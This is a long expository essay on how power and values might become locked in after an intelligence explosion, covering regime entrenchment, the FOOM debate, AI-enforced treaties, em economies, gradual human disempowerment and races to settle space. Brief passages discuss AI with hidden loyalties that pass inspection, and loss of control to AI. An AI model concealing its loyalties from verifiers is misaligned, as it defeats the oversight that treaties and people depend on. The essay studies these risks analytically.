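A ruler who gains control could make it permanent in stages, without a plan for the distant future. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for only ten years. It uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether such a regime lasts forever depends on how its risk of losing power changes from stage to stage.

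| Stages completed | Years in power | Chance of surviving, 10% risk in every stage | Chance of surviving, 10% risk that halves each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |

If the risk per stage is constant, the chance of survival tends to zero, whereas a risk that halves at each stage leaves an 81% chance, the same as for an AI institution. Even with a constant 10% risk per stage, roughly one regime in eight lasts ten million years, because each stage is twice as long as the last and so the yearly risk keeps falling. If every stage lasted only ten years, the same risk would leave about one regime in 38,000 after 1,000 years. The regime's long-term survival depends almost entirely on the assumption that it can use each secure period to secure another twice as long.

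The first ten years may be the hardest, because the regime would have to survive the upheaval of an intelligence explosion before its defences were complete. Measures that people wanted for other reasons would help it. For example, a government might introduce mass surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and later use it against its opponents.

Each stage must also reduce the dangers of the next one. More police may stop a rebellion, but they don't stop rulers from changing their minds or quarrelling over the succession. MacAskill gives the example of Mary I of England, who tried to entrench Catholicism by having Protestants burned at the stake and ordering everyone to attend Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The AI judges and enforcers in the previous case would deal with this problem by outlasting the ruler who appointed them.

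Rulers would have a strong motive to keep power, because power makes almost any goal easier to pursue. Even those who did not want to rule forever might fear that fascists would replace them. If rulers expected to live for thousands of years, self-interest alone would be enough to make them want to stay in power.

The original regime doesn't have to survive for its influence to last. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and then builds a world order on liberal ideas, the American founders may already have secured lasting influence for some of their values. Those values would have lasted through changes of government and amendments that the founders didn't foresee.

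### Why the lead might spread

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson mainly disputed that the increase would be local. According to Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, he thought AI developers would advance much as other industries do, by using one another's work. A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, and developers who share improvements should usually beat one who works alone.

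Hanson also thought that a capable mind needs a large store of knowledge and skills, which many people build up gradually, and that better designs alone would contribute much less. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but he doubted that even this would let one AI take over the world.

Sotala adds a formula, adapted from computing, for how much a group gains from being very good at one thing. If a fraction f of its work depends on some ability, and that ability becomes n times better, its overall performance improves by a factor of

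1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If AI makes 80% of a laboratory's work a thousand times faster, but the laboratory still has to wait for outsiders to supply chips and electricity, the laboratory becomes only about five times faster overall.

Yudkowsky replied that a group might stop needing outsiders if it had factories that could arrange matter atom by atom, because it could then make its own chips, solar cells and more factories. If it also had digital researchers who thought a thousand times faster than people, a one-day lead would equal nearly three years of human research. Hanson answered that production doesn't naturally become more local, because many goods are cheaper to make in large, central plants.

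Today's AI supports Hanson on the importance of knowledge, since language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and the companies that train them depend on a worldwide supply chain. But Yudkowsky's argument is about a group that can do its own research and manufacturing, and no such group exists yet. The two also disagreed less about speed than it may seem. In a later restatement that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson expects a transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months. Everyone's life would then change very fast, but growth alone would not produce a ruler, because with a steady doubling time of three months, a country one month ahead of its rival would stay just 26% larger.

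Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a guest contribution to Grace's post that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. AI companies have become much larger since then. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, and a team with a budget of that size would need to become about 120 times more productive. A reader pointed out that a project wouldn't need half the world economy if it could defeat or take over the main armies. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would use their armies to confiscate a dominant company's assets.

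Daniel Kokotajlo argues in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even if AI progressed gradually, one project could get further ahead than any nation did during the industrial revolution. He grants that there were always several leading nations in that period, and that they kept one another in check.

### Rivals who act early

A rival could intervene before it has lost. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, but it could decide the outcome. In the table of monthly leads, the leader is only 8% ahead after a year and 25% ahead after 20 months. A rival that expected to be helpless by month 24 would have good reason to sabotage the leader's data centres, threaten war or demand a share of the technology before then. In Sytsma's simulations, too, followers gained much more by intervening while the gap was small, and intervention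 generally did little once self-improving AI was driving the gap.

In reality nobody would know the value of T. A government that waited for proof might act too late, while one that acted on a false alarm could start a war over a lead that would have disappeared anyway. Early action therefore makes a permanent ruler less likely, but it could make the years before the outcome is settled very dangerous.

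### How close the developers were in 2026

In late November 2026, Parekh gave the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, 174. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January. The gap looks larger on private tests, whose questions are kept secret so that developers can't train for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

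Trailing AI developers have closed large gaps. On an average of four benchmarks compiled by SemiAnalysis, the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

These short gaps are good evidence that nobody had a decisive lead in public models, but weak evidence about what would happen if progress became much faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a four-month lead makes the leader's algorithms about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's, compared with 81 times if efficiency tripled every month.

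Copying could become harder as well. Parekh cites an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use only. Competitors couldn't train on the answers of a model they can't use, and public scores wouldn't show who was ahead. Leaks might also become rarer once AI systems did the research, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking. But one successful theft could then give a rival everything at once.

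### Treaties that AI enforces

Rivals who can't safely beat each other could make their balance of power permanent. MacAskill suggests in the same Forethought essay that two countries could agree on a treaty and require all their military and police AI to uphold it. If either government later wanted to break the treaty, its own army would refuse to help. Each side would have to verify the other's systems, which might be possible if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its weights.

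Both sides could gain from a treaty even if one was stronger. Suppose a fight for supremacy would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, and the leader had a 75% chance of winning the rest. On average, the leader would get 60% of the original total and the rival 20%. A treaty that gave the leader 70% and the rival 30% would be better for both, unless one of them cared only about ruling everything. The terms would reflect the balance of power when they signed, so a rival one month behind could expect nearly equal terms at month 12 and much worse ones at month 23.

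Verification would be difficult for the same reason coups are hard to prevent. An AI with a hidden loyalty might pass every inspection and still turn on the other side years later. Inspectors would probably have to follow its training from the beginning, and would also have to make sure that neither country had a secret data centre or robot factory. Unless they could do both, each side would have reason to keep forces outside the agreement.

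If enough members favoured one another and could enforce the rules, other countries would do better by joining the treaty, and it could grow into the kind of shared code that Bostrom counts as a singleton. He also thinks a singleton agreed on in advance could divide the benefits more equally than one created by whoever won the race.

Such treaties wouldn't have to last forever. Two countries might agree to 50 years of enforced peace and let their successors negotiate the next terms. But each would know when the other's army would be free again, and would have reason to start preparing well before then.

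## An economy of digital minds under open competition

If nobody gains a decisive lead and no treaty holds, many companies and governments will keep competing after an intelligence explosion, and they will be able to copy their workers like files. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes in detail what such an economy might look like. Its workers are "ems", Hanson's name for whole-brain emulations, which would think and feel much like the people they were copied from. Hanson assumed that ems are cheap to run and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applied standard economics.

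### Wages and growth when workers can be copied

Good engineers are well paid today partly because it takes more than twenty years to raise and train another one. An employer who is short of em engineers can simply copy one. Hanson gave the resulting wage in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*. In symbols, it is

wage = h + c/n + p

where h is the cost of running the hardware, c is the cost of training one em for the job, n is the number of copies made after training, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs $2,000 a year and training works out at $100,000 for each year of later work. Leaving out p, a single trained em has to earn $102,000 a year. With a million copies, the training costs ten cents each, and the wage falls to about $2,000.

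Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once ems made from a thousand different people competed for jobs. Humans couldn't live on such wages, so they would retire and live on investments in the em economy. Minimum-wage laws could keep pay higher, but a city that passed one would have to compete with cities that hadn't.

*Brain emulation economies* (2015), an earlier essay by Hanson, uses the same fact to explain why growth would speed up. Factories today can make machines faster than families and schools can produce skilled workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. A common textbook formula for output is

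Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26%. If factories can turn out ems as fast as machines, K and L double together, and so does output, until land or raw materials run short. Hanson puts the doubling time at a few weeks, based partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment and partly on a historical trend.

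| Era | Doubling time of the economy | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |
| Ems (forecast) | 1 month or less | 180 times or more |

Two past jumps are weak evidence of a trend. The argument about factories is stronger, and it applies to any worker that a factory can produce.

Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in one year and 17-million-fold in two. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience two calendar years as about 2,000 years.

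Hanson assumes that nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them, so the minds themselves would change little in this period. Competition would mostly affect which people employers copied. Copies of the thousand most productive people would make up most of the workforce. They would work perhaps twelve hours a day and would tend to be religious, married and conscientious. Their culture would return to the values of farming societies, such as honour, hierarchy and hard work.

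Ems need never die, but Hanson thinks they would eventually have to retire, because minds become inflexible with experience and after a few subjective centuries an em would lose out to younger ones. Under open competition, then, an immortal official who had become less useful would lose their job, whereas in the arguments for a permanent order, immortality helps rulers and officials stay in place.

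Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's book doesn't take selection seriously enough. Hanson often predicts what ems would do from what humans do, but employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson also expects workaholics, but ones as accomplished as today's Olympic champions and heads of state, and still inclined to fall in love and show off. If Caplan is right, even the first choice of whom to copy would leave very little of ordinary human life.

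Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived, which now looks wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company gives them. His arguments about wages and growth still apply, because a trained AI model is also a file that anyone with the hardware can copy. His predictions about em religion and romance apply less readily, since they depend on workers who used to be human. Developers can also alter an AI model far more than Hanson thought anyone could alter an em, so competition could shape AI models more than it would have shaped ems.

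### What selection might remove

In one scenario in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes how such selection might lead uploaded minds to hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software. A mind that needs to plan a project buys a planning module because the module is cheaper and better than its own abilities. If this goes on long enough, there may be no one left who experiences anything, even though the economy is as active and inventive as ever.

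In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop playing. Humour, music, dancing and flirtation take time and energy, and may have evolved partly because they advertise health and wit to possible mates and allies. An employer who can read a worker's complete record, or test a copy of the worker, doesn't need such advertising. A worker that doesn't enjoy music then has a small advantage over one that does.

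Whether selection would remove consciousness depends on whether consciousness is useful, which nobody knows. If experience is part of how a mind solves difficult problems, competition will preserve it. If it is a by-product that uses computing power, competition might remove it, as whales lost their feet. Hanson thinks the major human capacities are too entangled for ems to lose any of them completely, and that weaker interest in art, sex or parenting is more likely. That is plausible for an era of a year or two, but Bostrom's scenarios have no such time limit, so selection would have longer to act.

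### Futures that nobody chooses

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this kind of outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The term excludes compromises that leave every party a little disappointed and markets that people set up on purpose.

Agriculture is Assadi's main historical case. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win conflicts over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. A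 band that saw the drawbacks and refused to farm would only have lost its land sooner.

For now, societies can make some inefficient choices without losing much to competitors. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons to think this freedom is temporary. First, people can afford inefficient choices because they are far richer than they need to be to survive, but growth in wealth per person must eventually stop, and population growth could then use up the surplus. Second, technology is changing too quickly for selection to eliminate inefficient practices.

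Suppose one type of organisation starts as one in a million and leaves 10% more copies of itself each month than its rivals do. Selection would take about 12 years to bring it to half the total. If new technology changes what is advantageous every year, it would reach only about three in a million before the next change. Selection among cities, constitutions and moral codes would therefore have little time to work during an intelligence explosion. Selection among workers could be much faster, because an employer who finds a better worker can make a million copies the same day.

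### Why competition can end in either change or order

Once technology stops changing, slow selection among practices can finish. If one set of practices beats all the others, everyone ends up following it or disappears. The result is a stable order with no ruler, constitution or police. It lasts because anyone who departs from it is outcompeted, which makes it harder to overthrow than a government. Rebels have no central authority to seize, and persuading most people to abandon the practices wouldn't help if a minority kept following them.

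There may be no single winner, though. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three colours with different mating strategies. Each does well against one of the others and badly against the third, so the most common colour keeps changing. An economy could cycle similarly. Secretive firms might do well among trusting ones, suspicious firms among secretive ones, and trusting firms among suspicious ones, since trusting firms save the cost of checks. Other practices work best when everyone follows them, like driving on the left. Competition would preserve whichever practice became common first, so early accidents could have lasting effects even in a highly competitive economy.

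Assadi also describes how competition could alter the future even if it did not last forever. It might change what people and AI systems want. If they later formed a world government and chose their future deliberately, they would choose according to the values competition had given them. The world would then be stable and its rulers content with it, but almost no one from before the competition would have wanted it.

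### Three ways to prevent it

Assadi argues that any of three conditions could stop an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban profitable practices that nobody wants. It would have to last, because a government that broke up after a million years would have covered about a thousandth of the time that Earth may remain habitable. A world government might also decay for lack of competitors, a process Hanson calls "rot", or become the global tyranny that Caplan fears.

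Strong coordination among independent powers might have the same effect. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Governments also coordinated to restrict the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

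Military and economic rivals have a harder problem, because each may hide its strength or break its promises later. They could put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they cheated, or jointly build robots that enforce the agreement. Assadi illustrates the danger of joint engineering with a 2015 programming contest. For a nuclear disarmament treaty, contestants had to write inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

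The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group live as it liked no matter how efficient its neighbours became. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might protect settlements in space in the same way.

If a world without any of these conditions can't avoid an evolutionary future, the chance of one is at least the chance that all three are missing:

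P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither)

Assadi offers no estimates, so the numbers here are purely illustrative.

| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| No lasting world government | 0.6 |
| No strong coordination, given the step above | 0.7 |
| No strong defensive advantage, given both steps above | 0.6 |
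| All three missing | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 25% |

The 25% is a lower bound because a world government might still allow competition. But it leaves out the possibility that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. If the chance of that is 20%, it lowers the estimate from 25% to 20%.

The bound holds only if nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Assadi finds it hard to see what else would, but competition might be too weak to decide much. Many features of a society, such as its music or its funeral customs, may have almost no effect on whether it wins. If there were only a 50% chance that unrestrained competition would push the world somewhere nobody wanted, the bound would drop to about 13%. Still, dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. To get the original bound below 1% with three equal probabilities, someone would have to be at least 78% sure at each step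 that the condition would hold.

### Whether values can escape competition

Many people who expect a lasting order think that competition will eventually stop favouring some values over others. Assadi traces one version of the argument to a 2012 blog post by Carl Shulman, which Paul Christiano later developed. Suppose one group wants to fill the world with art and another wants only to grow. The art lovers know that buying paintings now would leave them behind, so if they are patient, they will work and invest exactly as their rivals do, and buy the paintings once they are safe. Competition then rewards patience and skill, whatever a group's ultimate goal.

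But the art lovers have to make sure that whoever inherits their wealth still loves art. Each time they build a more capable AI to manage it, they have to check the AI's goals, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Their rivals may accept any powerful successor, in which case they can skip the checks, try stranger designs and send out copies without worrying about what the copies will come to believe.

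MacAskill claims that people who can edit their preferences, or design their successors, will make values more stable. One objection is that some will freeze their values but lose to those who keep adapting. Similarly, a company that had committed in 1990 to never revising any of its decisions would probably not have survived.

A defender can answer that the company needed to change its methods, not its ultimate purpose. Someone can want the same thing for a million years and still adopt every useful invention. This is right in principle, but if an AI's goals and knowledge are stored in the same weights, it may be difficult or impossible to update the knowledge without changing the goals.

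How much the checks matter depends on how long they put the careful group at a disadvantage. Suppose the two groups start out equal in size, and the checks cause the careful group's size relative to the reckless group's to fall by 5% each month.

| Time spent checking new designs | Careful group's size relative to the reckless one |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% |
| 5 years | 5% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

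If new generations of AI keep arriving forever, the careful group's share shrinks to nothing. But if technology matures after two years, the group can stop paying for checks on new designs while it still has a substantial share, which it might be able to defend or bargain with. Competition would then have changed the balance of values without eliminating any of them.

Even under a single world power, competition could still affect which values prevail, because ministries, companies and AI systems could compete for budgets and promotions. An official who cares most about getting promoted has an advantage over one who cares about the constitution, unless the promotion system is very carefully designed.

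### Losing control one job at a time

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner asked, a process they called "gradual disempowerment". In their scenario, companies replace workers, and later managers, because AI is cheaper and better. Governments that no longer depend on people's labour and taxes have less reason to listen to them. Much of culture comes from AI, which may exploit human weaknesses. Each loss makes the others worse. People with no economic role, for example, find it harder to influence the state, which is then less likely to protect what income they have left.

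*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls this the "Phase 2" problem, which remains after people have solved alignment and prevented the worst kinds of misuse. It adds that "gradual" here might mean only a few years.

A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment*, an online post about the argument, asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop a system that was starving the voters. People who own the companies that replace them will be richer than before, but many people own no shares, and ownership is worth something only while a state enforces it. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, so the argument needs an explanation of how elections would stop working before most people noticed they were worse off.

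In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the broader criticism that this account ignores how people respond to what they expect. When customers expect their bank to fail, they withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause political conflict well before the AI arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" and expects it to send different countries in different directions.

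This makes a smooth decline less plausible, and the local campaigns that have already stopped American data centres support it. But opposition may fail. A country that bans AI workers gives up growth unless its rivals ban them too, the same problem early farmers' neighbours had. Opponents may also run out of time, because Hanson's em era could begin and end between two elections.

### Do rival states have to neglect their citizens?

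The political scientist Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe, who have worked together on the history of this problem, argue that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied to MacInnes at a 2025 workshop. Patell argued from evolutionary game theory that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare.

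A standard repeated game (not necessarily Patell's) shows one way this could work. Suppose each government gains 3 points a year if both look after their citizens, and 1 point if both cut welfare to pay for the contest. If only one cuts welfare, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each threatens to cut welfare permanently if the other ever does. A government that breaks the arrangement gains 2 extra points once, then loses 2 in every later year. So a government will keep looking after its citizens unless it cares very little about the future.

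The arrangement fails if one year's advantage is enough to conquer the other side, because the loser can't punish the winner in later years. An intelligence explosion could create such an advantage. The arrangement is also harder to maintain among many states. With fifty, cheating is harder to spot, and a government that cuts welfare in response also harms the 48 others that did nothing wrong. However, the number of powers may fall. Hanson expects most ems to live in a few enormous cities, because virtual meetings don't cause traffic jams, and thinks that only a few huge nations would then matter.

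Historical research complicates the idea that rivalry between states causes governments to neglect their citizens. *Technological change and the international system* found that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states. That suggests rivalry would push governments to replace people with AI sooner. But *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* questions whether foreign competition makes rulers extract more from their subjects, since rulers have reason to take as much as they can anyway. If so, a world government without rivals might neglect its citizens just as badly.

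The summary's author, who helped run the workshop, came away worried. In the author's own view, nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI, and the best plan still seemed to be basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

### Hanson's defence of changed descendants

Hanson (2025) doubts that a future shaped by competition deserves so much fear. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, they argue that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want once it becomes powerful, so advanced AI will want strange things, kill us to get them, and probably feel no joy. Hanson answers that this argument would apply equally to any descendants who change through training or natural selection, including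 human ones, so anyone who accepts it should also want to stop our great-grandchildren from changing.

Hanson rejects three of the claims behind the argument. He thinks joy is probably common among minds, and that past training does tell us something about what minds later want. He also doubts that all our influence must come at the start, since there might be a long period in which people respond to how AI systems behave and reward the behaviour they like. Some people told him that AI is different because it will change faster, but he sees no reason to care about calendar time rather than how much the minds involved have experienced.

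Commenters on the essay debated the claim about training. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave people rough detectors for valuable food and ice cream triggers them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries that way. Another commenter quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry on dogs, which are mostly friendly because humans decide which of them breed. AI companies likewise decide which models to keep, and mostly want helpful ones. This supports Hanson's hope for continuing influence, but only while people control the copying, and in an open economy of digital minds, the minds themselves might control it.

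Hanson is surely right that change alone isn't a loss. Foragers would have disliked much about farming life, farmers would dislike much about ours, and few of us want to go back. In *The Age of Em*, he asks readers to try hard to see the em world as its inhabitants would before disowning them, and he thinks most ems would be glad to exist. This request is more persuasive for ems, who would share our emotions and in some cases remember being human, than for AI systems designed from scratch. People in every culture make friends, tell jokes and grieve, but a designed mind might do none of these things. In Bostrom's first scenario, everyone has handed over their thinking to unconscious software, so there would be no one whose point of view readers could take.

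## Settling other star systems: fixed shares or an endless race

Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future. In space, the most likely of them seems to be a strong defensive advantage. If distance protects settlers, the first division of the stars could last as long as the stars shine. But nobody owns other star systems yet, and a race to claim them might favour people who care about little except claiming more.

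### How soon settlement could begin

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can use local materials to build copies of itself and much else. They assumed the replicator would weigh 30 grams, including its AI. For comparison, the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into trees. A fixed launcher, such as a long row of electromagnets, would accelerate the probe, which would then need fuel only to slow down on arrival.

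The power would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it out of the planet Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels would power the first mines, and the mined material would be made into more collectors, which would power more mines. Even if each batch of material took five years to process, Mercury would be dismantled in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

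If the launchers then used all the swarm's power, the launches would take this long:

| Engine for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

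The 500-ton replicator comes from a cautious 1980 design. The 30-gram one is much more speculative, since nobody knows how to build anything like it. The journeys would take far longer than the launches. At half the speed of light, a probe would need 200,000 years to travel 100,000 light years, roughly the width of our galaxy.

Forethought concludes from figures like these that widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. Better robots could shorten the 31 years. A commenter on Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* calculated that if industry in space doubled every month, it could dismantle Mercury in about four years, ignoring limits such as waste heat.

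Without rivals, there would be little reason to hurry. The expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, but so slowly that a year's delay would put only about one of the 4.1 billion beyond reach. Toby Ord has recommended that humanity spend a long time reflecting on its values before it spreads to the stars. If nobody else was leaving, humanity would lose about a hundred galaxies by reflecting for a century. But if a rival left at once and travelled just as fast, the group that stayed to reflect would reach every galaxy a century after the rival.

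### Who gets the stars

If star systems are much easier to hold than to seize, their owners can keep them indefinitely. In that case, Forethought expects the first allocation to have a very strong influence on the final one, even if owners later trade or give away some systems. It considers three ways to allocate them: first-come claims, an auction, and division by an agreed principle.

The choice could matter enormously. Suppose the leading space power has 90% of the world's launch capacity, 40% of its wealth and 5% of its people. Some rich rivals have 9%, 50% and 25%, and everyone else has the rest. If first-come claims follow launch capacity and auction results follow wealth, the shares are:

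| Rule | Leading space power | Rich rivals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Auction | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Equal shares for every person | 5% | 25% | 70% |

First-come claims and auctions would each turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. First-come claims would reward whoever had the best launchers at the time, even if others soon caught up. An auction would reward whoever was richest on the day of the sale, and also whoever was most patient. Most people would pay little for stars that their descendants couldn't use for thousands of years, so a movement that wanted to spread its beliefs across the galaxy might buy many of them cheaply.

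Equal shares look fairer, but many owners would probably sell theirs to the same patient buyers. The rule would also need a date after which new people would not receive a share, or a group could enlarge its total by copying digital people. Forethought adds that any agreed principle might be misguided, and the result would then be very hard to correct.

Settlements with secure borders could still change internally. One that was 10,000 light years away would wait 20,000 years for the answer to any question it sent home. Unless every probe carried the same AI judges, as in the constitution case, settlers could develop very different customs, governments and moral beliefs while still owning exactly the stars they started with.

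The allocation might also be decided before any probe leaves. Stone thinks whoever first builds a Dyson swarm could control the solar system and stop others from launching. In Stone's model, a rival that started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, so matching a project that began with $500 million would take $40 billion. Collectors closer to the Sun would also shade those further out. One commenter replied that no power with the necessary technology would wait four years, because everyone would see the danger of falling behind. Another doubted that anyone could build so much industry secretly. These objections are good reasons to expect several competitors, but they also suggest that the competitors would all be in a great hurry.

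### Hanson's race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) examines how such a hurry would affect the settlers themselves. In the model, settlers land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" to found new colonies. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. Colonies have different goals and act independently.

Suppose a colony starts with one unit of resources, doubles its resources every year, and uses one unit to make each seed. After 20 years it can launch about a million seeds. If one in a thousand survives the trip, it founds about a thousand new colonies. A colony that launches after ten years can send only about a thousand seeds and founds about one new colony. But if flights take 20 years, a line of colonies that always launches after ten years takes 30 years for each step, while a line that waits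 20 years takes 40. The faster line reaches new stars first, and the slower line soon finds them taken.

Hanson writes the number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found as

G = R / (C · A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is how many seeds it must launch for one to survive. As long as G is above 1 at the frontier, some colonies can get ahead by leaving sooner or flying further, at the cost of having fewer descendants. This continues until G falls to 1. The frontier then moves at the highest speed it can sustain, and each colony there leaves just one successor on average.

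Settlers at the frontier would have to put everything they could into speed and into seeds that survive. If it takes a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive, a million seeds that are twice as tough would work equally well. The settlers would have nothing left for art, comfort or long-term projects. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that take a long time to exploit would stay unused, and the few colonists left behind would mainly want to catch up.

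This model is compatible with the case for secure borders. It assumes that the first seed to land keeps its oasis, and secure possession makes the race more intense because the winner never has to give anything back. A galaxy could therefore have a frantic frontier with a quiet region behind it. Even the frontier would be stable in one respect, since its settlers would behave much the same way for millions of years.

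The prediction depends on how often settlers stop. *Space races*, a later paper, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to work, whereas long-range probes like those in *Eternity in six hours* need only a few. With hops of 50 light years, crossing our galaxy would take about 2,000 generations. A type of colonist that left 1% more descendants per generation could grow from one in a million to half the total in about 1,400 generations. If probes flew straight to their destinations in three generations, the same advantage would add only about 3% to that type's numbers.

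If the 30-gram replicator is possible, selection during the journey would probably be weak, and the competition would happen around the Sun, among the people deciding what to launch and when. Hanson also found that in many cases selection would favour settlers who waited to leave until growth at home had slowed, because until then they could gain more by building up resources.

An agreement could in principle prevent the race, but it would be hard to enforce. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion with Wei Dai, Hanson noted that if cheats slipped ahead of an agreed frontier, the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Enforcement would have to begin before departure, for example by controlling the launchers or sending AI inspectors with every probe. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial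 era.

### Competitors who can't be bought off

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, divides the dangers of competition into two kinds. One is the "negative-sum" contest, in which everyone ends up worse off than they would under some available agreement. For example, two groups that want to use the stars for different purposes might both waste fuel racing to reach them, though both would prefer to go slower and divide the stars between them. This gives them a reason to negotiate, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology would help them reach a deal and keep it.

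The other kind arises when one set of values has a built-in advantage. The patient art lovers in the economy of digital minds, who copy their rivals until they are safe, assume there is no such advantage. Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a group of "locusts", who want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose they could burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Locusts would do it, but anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even to fill it with paperclips, would refuse. Locusts also couldn't be bribed to slow down, because speed and consumption are what they want. If they also enjoyed building weapons, nobody could negotiate an end to an arms race with them.

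When groups start from the same place, a small difference in speed could decide which one holds a distant star. If one group travelled at half the speed of light and another went 1% faster, the faster group would reach a star 1,000 light years away about 20 years before its rival. Stone guesses that a new settlement might need about 20 years to build a basic Dyson swarm, after which it would be much harder to conquer. Beyond that distance, the faster group would usually have time to build a swarm before its rival arrived.

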